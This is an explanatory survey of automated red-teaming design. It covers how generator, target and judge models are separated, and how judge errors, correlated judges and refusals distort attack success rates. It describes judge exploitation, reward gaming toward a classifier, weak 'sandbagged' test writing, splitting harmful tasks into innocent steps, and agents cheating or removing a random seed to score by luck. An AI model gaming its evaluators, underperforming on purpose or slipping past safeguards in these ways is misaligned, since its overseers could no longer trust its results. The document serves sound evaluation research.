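# Isolating generator agents from their evaluators in automated red-teaming

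## The roles in an automated red-team test, and what isolation means

In automated red-teaming, one language model writes inputs meant to make another model fail, and a third model or an ordinary program decides whether it did. Developers use it to look for weaknesses in AI systems and to compare systems by how often they fail. Many designers isolate the model that writes the tests from whatever scores them, which means running it in its own session, withholding the scoring rules and limiting the files and tools it can reach. Whether the tests find real weaknesses depends a good deal on what information each part of the system can access. Designers use isolation partly because a model given the scoring rules may write tests that score well without exposing a real weakness, and partly because a model shown the whole harmful purpose of a test may refuse to write it.

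### From human attackers to agents

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. In AI, the term now covers structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

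People can write the attacks by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers to try to provoke chat models built by the AI company Anthropic into harmful replies. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote about 80% of them. After each conversation, the workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and Ganguli and colleagues used the average rating as one of their measures of success.

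By then, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had used a "red" model to write the test questions. The target model answered them, and a classifier flagged the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller Gopher model, trained on human-labelled dialogues, served as the classifier. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as its reward, and the rate passed 40%. But this training had narrowed the questions largely to one successful approach, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

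Newer generators are agents, meaning language models that call tools and act over many steps. The red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks up what worked on similar goals, picks a strategy from a library, plants its attack in a prompt, an email or a tool description, and revises the attack after a failure. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a similar attacker that chooses each new attempt based on the record and outcome of earlier ones.

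### One test, from goal to feedback

Suppose a bank runs a support agent that can look up accounts but must never reveal one customer's balance to another. A tester builds a copy of the bank with invented customers. One of them, Daniel Reyes, is the caller. Another, Ruth Adler, has £4,182.16 in her account.

The support agent is the *target*, the model or agent under test. The *generator* is the model or agent that writes the adversarial test; papers also call it the attacker, auditor, proposer or red-team model. The *goal* is the failure that the test tries to produce, as the tester states it to the generator. Here, it is to get the target to tell Reyes the balance of Adler's account. The generator first has Reyes explain that he handles his aunt's bills and needs to know whether she can pay the rent. The target opens Adler's account, finds that Reyes has passed no identity check for it,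 and declines. The *evaluator* is whatever decides if a test exposed a failure. It reads the record and returns a no. The generator then receives feedback that the target opened the account but stopped at the identity check. In the next attempt, Reyes complains that his transfer to Adler went through twice and asks what her account shows now. The target tells him £4,182.16. The evaluator returns a yes, and the episode ends.

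*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four banking agents on 107 scenarios of roughly this kind. The simulated caller has a private goal and no free access to the bank's database, so it can learn a protected detail only if the agent reveals it. Each agent resisted in five to eight of the nine data-extraction scenarios, according to a model that graded the transcripts.

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, write the loop in symbols. In round k, the test xₖ runs on task q and produces a trajectory τₖ = Exec(q, xₖ), which holds the target's replies, its tool calls, what the tools returned and the resulting state of the environment. The evaluator J turns this into a verdict, yₖ = J(q, τₖ), of 0 or 1. After a 0, a critic C writes a diagnosis, cₖ = C(τₖ), and a proposer P uses it to write the next test, xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ). The designer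 can give P the bare verdict, the diagnosis, the whole trajectory or the rules inside J, and each choice makes a different experiment.

The usual summary of many such episodes is the *attack success rate*, the share of tests, or of goals, for which the evaluator reports a failure of the target. The two denominators can give very different rates. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define the rate over individual inputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. They work through a case with 392 attempts per goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A bank agent that leaks a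 balance in one conversation out of a hundred could therefore score 1% when the rate counts tests and 98% when it counts goals.

### Goal and criteria, judge and oracle

The *criteria* are the rules the evaluator uses to decide whether the failure occurred. They have to be derived from the goal, and this step can go wrong. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a language model turns each goal into five yes/no questions, where a yes means that the goal has happened. For the bank, one question might be "Does the reply state a sum as the balance of Ruth Adler's account?" The criteria in *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work through online business software, are more concrete. For each scenario, they must name an item that can be copied exactly, such as a token, a web address or a destination.

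A *judge* is an evaluator that is itself a model and works from a rubric or learned labels. An *oracle* is a program that checks what happened, such as a changed record or a sent email. In the bank, an oracle could search every message to Reyes for the string "4,182.16", but it would miss an agent that told him "a little over four thousand pounds". A judge would probably catch that, but might also count a balance the agent had made up as a disclosure. Chen and colleagues argue that model judges can be gamed, so they check the state of the environment with a program, which they call a "verifiable judge". Pai and Xian also plan program checks, but their reported results rely on a judge alone. They warn that such a judge can pass a transcript as safe despite a prohibited action or a disclosure.

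However, an oracle is reliable only if its criteria capture the harm being tested for. Perez and colleagues used a text pattern to search 100,000 chatbot replies for phone numbers and found 3,206 that contained one. Some of those were helpline numbers that the chatbot had cited correctly, so the program could work as intended and still flag harmless replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between the true success criteria and the evaluator that stands in for them. They call the true criteria the "oracle." Testers usually cannot consult these criteria, so in this paper the word means nearly the opposite of a program that anyone can run.

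### What designers isolate

Designers can withhold the judge's criteria from the generator, which is then told to extract Adler's balance but not which questions the judge will use to score the attempt. A generator that had those questions could have Reyes ask for a sample bank letter with Adler's name and a made-up balance. If the agent wrote the letter, the judge would find a sum stated as her balance and return a yes, even though no customer data had left the bank. This is *judge exploitation*, which means scoring a success by triggering the judge's errors with no real failure of the target.

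They can also separate the conversations. *Context isolation* means running the roles in separate sessions, each of which receives only chosen information from the others. Ordinary agent-building software already supports this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a main session can hand work to "subagents". *Create custom subagents* says that each has its own context window, instructions and permissions. The subagent returns a summary to the main session, which never receives the logs and files behind it.

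An agent's permissions matter separately from its context. *Tool restriction* limits which files, networks and actions an agent can reach. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but cannot change them. A generator that starts in a fresh session with instructions that don't mention scoring is still not isolated from the criteria if it can open the grading script. A generator with access to the bank's database could also read Adler's balance and type it into Reyes's message. If the agent under test then repeated the balance, a poorly designed oracle would flag it.

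Designers most often leave the underlying model shared between roles. In Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent is an isolated instance of Claude that starts without the history of the conversation. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, can be the same as the main session's. Kang and colleagues deliberately use one model for target, critic and proposer within each comparison, so that only the division of roles varies. Pai and Xian use one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both to play the fraudulent caller and to judge the result. Separate sessions of one model have separate memories but the same blind spots. If the model does not classify "yes, she can easily cover the rent" as revealing something about a balance, it is unlikely to try to elicit that answer as generator or to flag it as judge. Perez and colleagues noted early on that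 biases from training data limit both the question-writer and the classifier, although they did not measure by how much.

### Who is isolated from whom

Isolating the generator from the evaluator means hiding the criteria, and sometimes the verdicts, from the generator. *AgentRedBench*, by contrast, gives its attacker up to five attempts and lets it read the judge's written verdicts on the earlier ones. This helps most when an attempt failed on a detail that the criteria specify, such as a phrase or destination. Even a yes-or-no verdict gives the generator some information about the criteria, so a designer who wants to provide feedback without compromising the score may add a *held-out evaluator*, which gives the generator no feedback and is used only for the final score. The benefit depends on how different the two evaluators are. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an experiment in which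 a scoring model picked the most promising responses and a separate judge ruled on them, but the experimenters had trained both in the same way on data from the same distribution.

Isolation also means keeping the generator's account of its attack from the evaluator. If a generator reports that "the agent disclosed the balance", the judge should not see that claim and should work from the transcript and the bank's records. The crowdworkers' self-ratings lacked this separation. Anthropic reports from its work on long-running coding agents that agents reliably grade their own output too kindly. The company found that using a separate agent for grading does not by itself remove the leniency, but that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

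How strictly to isolate the generator from the target depends on whom the test is meant to imitate. Real callers cannot read a bank's internal rules, but some will know them well, and *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) gives its generator the target's full policy document to simulate such a user. Kang and colleagues go further in one of their set-ups and ask the target's own session to write the next attack on itself, so its context contains both its safety rules and the harmful purpose. The session may decline to write the test, which is a *generator refusal* and is different from the target declining to comply with a test. It may also produce a *weak attempt*, which is a test that does not carry out the requested strategy, even though the session did not refuse to write it. Kang and colleagues call this "non-refusal sandbagging" and make no claim about intent.

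### Two ways a suite can mislead

A suite can report failures that are not real. This can happen because the generator exploits the judge or triggers the judge's mistakes by accident, and sometimes because the goal itself is flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political uses of chatbots. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. This kind of error is measured by *precision*, the share of reported failures that are real, which a tester can estimate by having people check a sample of the reported cases.

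A suite can also miss real failures, which Perez and colleagues thought the worse fault in a classifier. The evaluator may overlook a leak, or the generator may never write the test that would have exposed it. Pai and Xian kept heavily safety-tuned models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 out of the caller's role because such models often declined to play a fraudster. The attack then never reached the bank's agent, which would have looked safer than it was. Precision does not measure missed failures, so a suite that reports one genuine leak and misses fifty still has perfect precision.

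Both errors affect *validity*, the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it about the target. A report that the evaluator returned "yes" in 40% of episodes may be accurate, but it supports the claim that the bank's agent gives away balances only if those verdicts are correct. To conclude from a low rate that the agent is safe, a tester needs some reason to think that a competent attacker really tried.

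## What designers say each agent may see and do

The designer of an automated red-team must decide what to tell the generator about the test it is writing. The designs below nearly always give it the goal. They differ in whether they also give it the criteria, the verdicts on earlier attempts, the judge's reasons for those verdicts, and the target's *trace*, the step-by-step record of its replies and tool calls. Published papers and manuals are good evidence of what designers do and the reasons they give for it.

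Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator at OpenAI that works from a goal and a record of its own earlier attempts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers have a language model write a scoring rubric for each goal, and only the judge receives the rubric. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) gives its generator the target's trace after each failure, and *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives its generator the grading code as well. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an "auditor" model holds a live conversation with the target, and a judge scores it afterwards. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team.

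The table lists what the generator receives in each design.

| Design | Goal | Criteria | Verdicts on its attempts | Judge's reasons | Target's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | In the prompt | Only through the reward | Yes, between attempts and as reward | No | No |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | In the prompt | Only through the reward | As reward during training | No | No |
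| Zhou and colleagues | In the prompt | Not in the prompt; through the reward in the trained version | Yes, since a new round follows only a failure | No | Yes |
| Petri, as Meridian Labs documents it | Usually, in the instructions for each audit | Not specified | Not during the audit | Not during the audit | Yes, as the conversation unfolds |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | In the prompt | Yes, as grading code | Yes, as a score | No separate explanation | Yes |

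### Goals in the prompt, criteria in the reward

In OpenAI's December 2024 design, a language model first writes a long list of instructions, each paired with a criterion. For example, the instruction might be to get the target to persuade a user to exercise daily, and the criterion would be that the reply urges daily exercise. The generator's prompt contains the instruction and a crude example of an attack. The judge receives the criterion as a yes-or-no question, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the generator's reward.

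Harmless goals like this one work for *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output and the target reads them while doing another task. Beutel and colleagues also trained generators to make the same target, GPT-4 Turbo, produce unsafe text.

The full reward multiplies four parts:

R = R(success) × R(similarity) × R(diversity) × R(length)

The similarity part rewards the generator for staying close to the example attack, so that attacks on different goals remain different. The diversity part rewards it for departing from its own earlier attempts at the same goal, and the length part penalises padding. The reward multiplies its parts, so an original attack that fails gets almost no reward. In training, the generator makes five attempts at each goal. Because it is rewarded for diversity, it receives its earlier attacks and whether they worked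 before each new attempt, but not the target's replies.

For unsafe text, half of the success part of the reward comes from the goal-specific question and half from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of harmful text. The published success rate relies only on the Moderation API, which is not a held-out evaluator because the generator trained on its scores. For injections, machine-written questions of the same kind determine both the reward and the final grade, although the goals in the final test are new to the generator.

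These experiments show that a generator can learn an evaluator's standard through training without ever reading it. Beutel and colleagues trained one comparison generator with the Moderation API as its only measure of success. The API flagged the target's replies in 96% of its attempts, but its success rate was 0 when measured by the goal-specific questions. Generators trained with the combined reward also came to favour the API. Those trained to make several attempts per goal scored 79% to 86% by the API and 3% by the questions. The researchers observe that the generator often optimised for the API and largely ignored the question about its goal.

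This happens because training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the bank's judge rewards requests for a sample letter with an invented balance, training shifts the generator towards such requests, even though the generator never receives the judge's question. Keeping the criteria out of the generator's prompt hides their wording but does not stop the generator from adapting to them.

Much of the flagged text may have been unsafe, but on a subject the tester had not asked about, so the 96% does not show that the API misjudged the replies. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge the more serious risk of judge exploitation, but they have only anecdotal evidence that narrower questions reduce it.

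### Rubrics that only the judge receives

The NVIDIA pipeline extends the same separation to any goal that a tester can put into words. A large model, Qwen3-235B, writes examples of the goal and ways of disguising a request for it, which go into the generator's prompt, and the rubric, which goes to the judge. The generator, which starts as the much smaller Qwen3-8B, receives 1 for an attack that the judge passes, 0 for one that fails and −0.2 for output too garbled to use. The researchers found that using the target model as judge generally worked better than using Qwen3-8B as judge for every target. When the target was Qwen3-8B, the same model was therefore generator, target and judge at the start of training.

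For part of the final test, the team used an evaluator that had played no part in training. It consisted of "detectors" from garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Most of these detectors are programs that search for patterns in text. The team applied them to six goals also kept out of training, such as getting the target to write code that imports nonexistent software packages. Of the designs in the table, this one comes closest to using a held-out evaluator.

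On the training goals, where a larger judge applied the same kind of rubric, the success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% after it. On the new goals, scored by the detectors, it rose from 21% to 29%, and a generator from another training run reached 38%. The gain may be smaller because the generator had partly learned how rubric judges tend to score, or because the goals were unfamiliar. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* changes the goals and the evaluator at the same time, so its figures can't be used to separate the two explanations.

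The separation also had a drawback. For some of the new goals, every generator scored zero because the model that wrote the prompts had changed the goal so much that the generator was pursuing something the detector did not check. No component compared the generator's instructions with the detector, so the mismatch showed up only in the results. These zeros don't show whether the target was safe. The researchers recommend vetting the goal descriptions carefully, which in practice means that someone has to see both the generator's instructions and the detector.

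In earlier experiments, the team trained generators on one goal at a time and used a garak detector directly as the reward. The malware detector looked for code in the target's reply. In one attack that the researchers present as a success, the generator asks for a basic network-monitoring script, and the target supplies one with warnings about authorisation. A generator can satisfy a detector like that without seeing the detector's code, by asking for any code at all. The team reports simpler attacks and more gaming of the reward in these experiments than in the later ones with rubrics. However, the later experiments also used many more goals and more detailed prompts, so the improvement may not come from the rubrics.

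### What the generator sees of the target

Zhou and colleagues built their system to test agents that use tools. GPT-5 first lists specific harmful outcomes for a given agent, such as leaking a password, and writes a plain "seed" test for each. A seed contains the user's request, the emails or files that the agent will find, and the sequence of tool calls that should lead to the harm. The generator then rewrites the seed using strategies from a library. If the target resists, the generator receives a trace of what the target did and tries again, for up to three rounds. Zhou and colleagues say that a generator can write a better attack if it can work out why the last one failed.

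The generator's prompt doesn't include the judge's instructions, but the seed nearly supplies the criteria because it names the outcome and the expected tool calls. The generator might also replace a hard test with an easier one, so the prompt includes an instruction to preserve the seed's outcome, intent and sequence of tool calls. The trained version also gives a reward of 0.2 for keeping the risk category, 0.2 for keeping the tool sequence and 0.4 for keeping the outcome and the intent. This total is halved, so perfect faithfulness adds at most 0.4. An attack that the judge passes earns 1, so a successful attack that abandons the seed still scores higher than a failed one that follows it.

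Petri gives its generator, called the auditor, the closest view of the target. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph, that describes a situation to set up. One published seed has the auditor pose as a hospital administrator to find out whether the target will switch off a monitoring system that could interfere with expensive treatments. The auditor uses the seed to invent the people, files and tools, then talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. Many seeds name the behaviour the researcher is looking for. Anthropic recommends detailed seeds because it found models weak at inventing high-level strategies.

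A generator that talks to the target can also elicit the behavior being tested by suggesting it. Anthropic wanted to know whether models acting as autonomous monitors would report wrongdoing on their own initiative. Early auditors sometimes cast the target as an assistant instead of a monitor and asked it leading questions about whom it should tell. In those cases, the test measured whether the target would follow a hint. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by rewriting the auditor's instructions.

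The judge scores the transcript only after the conversation ends, so the auditor cannot adjust to the verdict during an audit. In the current version, the judge gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and cites particular messages to justify each score. In its introduction to the tool, Meridian Labs assigns the seed to the auditor and the dimensions to the judge, but does not specify whether the auditor's own instructions describe the scoring, so the auditor may know the dimensions from the start.

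Even if the generator and evaluator do not exchange information directly, people carry it between them. Anthropic advises researchers to look at the highest-scoring transcripts and then refine their seeds, so a revised seed can reflect what the evaluator rewarded last time. This feedback is much slower than reinforcement learning, and a person can notice when it goes wrong.

The judge and the auditor may also be the same model. For its first comparison of 14 models, Anthropic used five models in both roles, in all 25 pairings, and averaged the scores. It found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Averaging reduces this bias but not errors that all five judges share.

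### One component for the tasks and their grading

Kulkarni and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built AgentHarm-Gen to test agents with custom tools, for which no ready-made grader exists. It uses one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for three jobs, each with its own prompt. The model turns descriptions of software into tools that an agent can call, writes harmful tasks that require those tools, along with the calls each task needs, and then writes a grading program for each task. The program checks whether the target made all the required calls and made them in the right order. It also uses a judge to decide, from the target's final reply, whether the target completed the task.

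A second agent, running on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, attacks the target. After a failed attempt, it receives the original request, its own latest version of that request, the target's replies and tool calls, the score and the grading module. It works out which requirements the attempt missed and writes a new version. The process stops when the score passes 0.95 or after four attempts in the standard set-up, and the best score counts.

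This arrangement avoids the mismatch that produced NVIDIA's zeros, because the grading model starts from the task itself. It also lets the attacker improve quickly. On 71 machine-written tasks, the average harm score against GPT-4o rose from 0.02 to 0.45 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after two revisions, and GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 97% to 39%.

Kulkarni and colleagues explain the rise by saying that the revised requests get past the target's safety training because they break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The example they print also names the tools to call, one after another. Two of the three checks measure those calls, so a target that follows the list passes both, whether or not the rewritten request is still harmful. The third check depends on a judge that sees only the final reply. The explanation may well be right, but a generator that has the grading code would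 also produce requests like these if it were fitting them to the grader.

Because one model writes both the task and its test, the two can also share that model's blind spots. The researchers acknowledge that their programs can give false positives and false negatives, for instance when the target reaches the same result in a different way. They leave it to future work to build harmless examples, which would reveal the false positive rate.

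### Framing, context isolation and tool restriction

Designers control a generator through what they tell it, what they leave out and what they allow it to do. *Framing* means telling the generator its role and the authorised purpose of its work. The example prompts in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* present the generator as helping a security engineer, and Zhou and colleagues present theirs as a member of a red team. Framing does not restrict what the generator can do. The claim of authorisation is true when a developer tests its own product, but the generator cannot check it, and someone without authorisation could make the same claim. Instead of relying on framing, Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training, because a safety-trained generator might refuse the work. The NVIDIA team used a safety-trained model.

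Context isolation withholds information by leaving it out of the text a model receives. An ordinary program assembles that text, and a model without tools can read nothing else during its session. NVIDIA's generator cannot consult the rubric because the rubric is not in the text it receives, so the restriction is enforced without an instruction. The restriction applies only within a session, however, because the model's weights may already contain some of the withheld information. Garak's detectors, for example, are public, so they could have been in a generator's original training data.

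Designers can withhold a test's purpose as well as its criteria. A September 2026 paper on skill cascades recommends giving each agent minimal information, partly so that none refuses. This removes a safeguard, because an agent that sees only part of the task has little basis for noticing that somebody is misusing the whole. It can also make the tests worse, since the agent cannot tell when its part no longer serves the goal.

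An agent that can open files and run commands also needs restrictions on its tools. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly thorough example from outside red-teaming, in which a coding agent has 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent that solves problems in mathematics, science or programming. The coding agent has an incentive to find the answers and write them into the agent it builds.

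Lu and colleagues use two *containers*, which are sealed environments with separate files. The coding agent works in one, and the other holds the answers and the grading system. When the agent submits a product, the second container runs it and returns limited feedback, such as which practice problems it got right. The second container also relays every call the agent makes to a language model, so that the agent cannot secretly use a stronger model or exceed its budget. Grading on the final test requires a secret key, which is inside a script that enters the agent's container only after the development period ends.

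An agent cannot get around these restrictions by persuasion, but it can still learn from the feedback. If a practice question has four options and the system reports whether each submission is right, an agent can find the answer in at most four submissions. The researchers check for such repeated guessing after the run, and they protect the final result by using different problems. Their auditing agent flagged five of 117 runs for cheating, and they report that none of the five gained a higher test score from it.

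The auditing agent is under a weaker restriction. It has full use of the files and the command line within the folder for the run it is examining. Its prompt tells it to change nothing, but its tools would let it edit the files. If the designer removed its write access, the rule would no longer depend on the agent's compliance. Zhou and colleagues' generator is likewise only instructed to preserve the seed, and Petri's auditor is only given guidance on when to back off. Rules about the quality of a test are hard to enforce except through instructions, because file permissions cannot stop an auditor from asking a leading question.

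### The comparisons that designers have run

Designers who say they isolate a generator to prevent gaming or refusals are predicting that these would occur without the isolation. Describing the design does not test that prediction. A test would remove the isolation and keep everything else the same.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to this. They used an untrained generator, DeepSeek R1, and varied the information it received about its failures. The first version made three independent attempts, the second received its earlier tests and a notice that they had failed, and the third received the full traces. The rates below cover only tests whose seed version the target had refused.

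| What the generator received | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Earlier tests and a notice of failure | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Full traces | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The generator did better against all three models when it saw more of the target. Against o4-mini, most of the gain came from the generator's own history, while the traces mattered more against the other two. A designer who isolates the generator from the target should therefore expect it to report fewer failures. But the experiment varies only how much the generator sees of the target, not how much it sees of the criteria. One judge scores all three versions, so we cannot tell from the table whether the extra successes were real. The judge agreed with human labels in 94 of 100 randomly chosen cases, but the researchers do not break that figure down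 by what the generator had received.

Beutel and colleagues changed the parts of the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues changed the number of attempts and tried a smaller attacking model. The smaller model cut the harm score against GPT-4o on an existing set of tasks from 0.83 to 0.60. They did not try an attacker without the grading code. The NVIDIA team compared judges and training targets, and Anthropic compared auditors and judges. Lu and colleagues report no runs with the containers joined, so it is unknown how many of the five flagged attempts would otherwise have succeeded.

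None of these teams reports a direct test of hiding the criteria. Kulkarni and colleagues could run one with a small change, because their attacker receives the grading code as a separate input. They could run the attacker on the same tasks with and without that code, and have people check the successes from both.

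## What statistics predicts when a generator can learn from its evaluator

A designer who has not run that comparison can still estimate how large the errors might be. The rates given here for the bank are illustrative.

### Fifty tries against one judge

Suppose the bank's agent never reveals a balance, and the judge wrongly flags a harmless conversation with probability f. It gets one harmless conversation right with probability 1 − f. If its mistakes on different conversations are independent, it gets N of them right in a row with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false success is

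P(false success) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 0.02 and N = 50, a judge that is right 98% of the time would report a leak on about 64% of the goals, even if the agent never leaks. The generator can get this result without learning anything about the judge, simply by retrying until an attempt is marked as a leak. The same calculation applies to the 392-attempt example from Chouldechova and colleagues. If the 1% is the judge's error rate rather than the target's failure rate, a perfectly safe target would show an attack success rate of 98%.

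An agent exploited this effect during the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents learn from feedback on long tasks. On a task based on the computer game NetHack, it removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of scoring well by luck.

Most targets have some real weaknesses, so extra attempts produce both real and false successes. Suppose 20 of the tester's 100 goals can succeed, each with a 10% chance per attempt, the other 80 never can, and the judge catches 90% of real leaks. After one attempt per goal, the suite reports about four successes, 48% of them real. If the generator makes up to 50 attempts per goal and stops at the first yes, the suite reports about 71 successes, of which 17 (23%) are real. The longer search finds most of the breakable goals, but precision falls because the generator runs out of breakable goals while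 false alarms continue to accumulate.

A tester who uses one evaluator for both the search and the final score will not notice this drop. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The paper checks the passing programs with extended versions of the tests and finds a gap, which it says would have been invisible if the original tests had been used for both search and scoring.

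The formula also generally fails to hold when the generator searches harder, because it assumes that f stays at 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, reports that false-positive rates can rise steeply when someone searches for inputs that a model judge will accept. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges become unreliable when the attacks, the target models or the data change. The 64% is therefore what a tester should expect from luck alone.

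### When a second judge helps

The tester could add a second judge that checks only the conversation the first one flagged and sends nothing back to the generator. If the second judge also misjudges 2% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the chance of a confirmed false success is 0.64 × 0.02, or about 1.3%. If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 64%.

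Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. For two judges with the same error rate f, whose errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second repeats a mistake of the first is f + ρ(1 − f). With f = 0.02 and 50 tries, this gives:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Chance that the second judge repeats the mistake | Chance of a confirmed false success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 0.21 | 23% | 14% |
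| 0.56 | 57% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 64% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had model judges choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, although each model was right in 91% to 93% of cases. On a smaller set of safety questions, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The judges in the study compared two answers at a time and erred far more often than 2% of the time, so the table shows how much correlation can matter but should not be used to predict the result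 for any particular pair.

A fresh session of the same model may add very little as a second judge. A judge with a 2% error rate on harmless conversations might have a 2% chance of misclassifying each one at random, or it might misclassify the same 2% every time. Running each conversation once can't distinguish these cases, and both produce a false success in 64% of searches. A second session cuts that to 1.3% if the errors are random but doesn't reduce it if they are the same every time. The search makes matters worse, because any harmless conversation that reaches the second session is one the model has already misclassified. Context isolation removes errors caused by something in the first session's context, such as the generator's claim to have succeeded, but not errors caused by the weights, which both sessions share.

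*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates these two sources of error and finds that repetition helps with the random part. On average, 11 runs were needed for a majority vote to have a 95% probability of matching the judge's verdict over 50 runs. But that verdict can be wrong. If a judge flags a harmless conversation six times in ten, a majority vote of nine runs flags it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found something similar on mathematics problems, where each call went to one of eight judges at random. Moving from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On 61% of the problems, the extra calls lowered the highest precision the system could reach.

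Using different models is better than using repeated sessions of one model, but it does not reliably make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are individually accurate. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on its panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items, when less than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not restore independence when every judge had the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found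 shared errors even between language models and a different type of judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data and conventions that the rubric leaves unstated, but its data cannot separate them.

The lowest correlation that Hossain and colleagues report, 0.07, is between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the tester would gain independence but lose accuracy. An oracle that searches the bank's outgoing messages for Adler's balance is probably a better second check on a model judge, since it doesn't have to interpret the conversation. It can still make the same mistake as the judge if the same person wrote both sets of criteria and left the same case out of each.

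The second judge also has to stay out of the search. If the generator resumes whenever the second judge rejects an attempt, the two judges act as one stricter judge, and no held-out evaluator remains. A false success then requires both judges to err on the same try. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.0004 per try, or 2% over 50 tries and 33% over 1,000.

### Refusals lower the reported rate

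The errors so far inflate the attack success rate, but a generator that refuses to write tests can deflate it. Let r be the share of tests that the generator refuses to write, s the share of written tests that really break the target, and t the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real breaks that it catches. Among written tests, the judge reports the real breaks that it catches, st, plus the harmless outcomes that it flags by mistake, (1 − s)f. If the tester counts refusals as failed attacks, then

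reported rate = (1 − r)[st + (1 − s)f]

With r = 0.40, s = 0.30, t = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the reported rate is 0.60 × (0.27 + 0.035), or 18.3%, although the target actually breaks in 30% of the tests it receives. Refusals cause nearly all of the shortfall. Without them, the reported rate would be 30.5%, because the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel out.

The judge's errors cancel only because the true rate happens to be close to 33%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The bank's judge would report a true rate of 1% as 5.9% and a true rate of 90% as 81.5%, so a suite that relies on it would make very safe agents look several times worse than they are.

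A tester who knows t and f can undo the judge's part of the error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the notation used here, if p is the reported rate among written tests, then

s = (p − f)/(t − f)

Putting in p = 0.305 recovers the true value of 0.30. But a tester who forgets the refusals and puts in 0.183 gets 0.156, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected figure.

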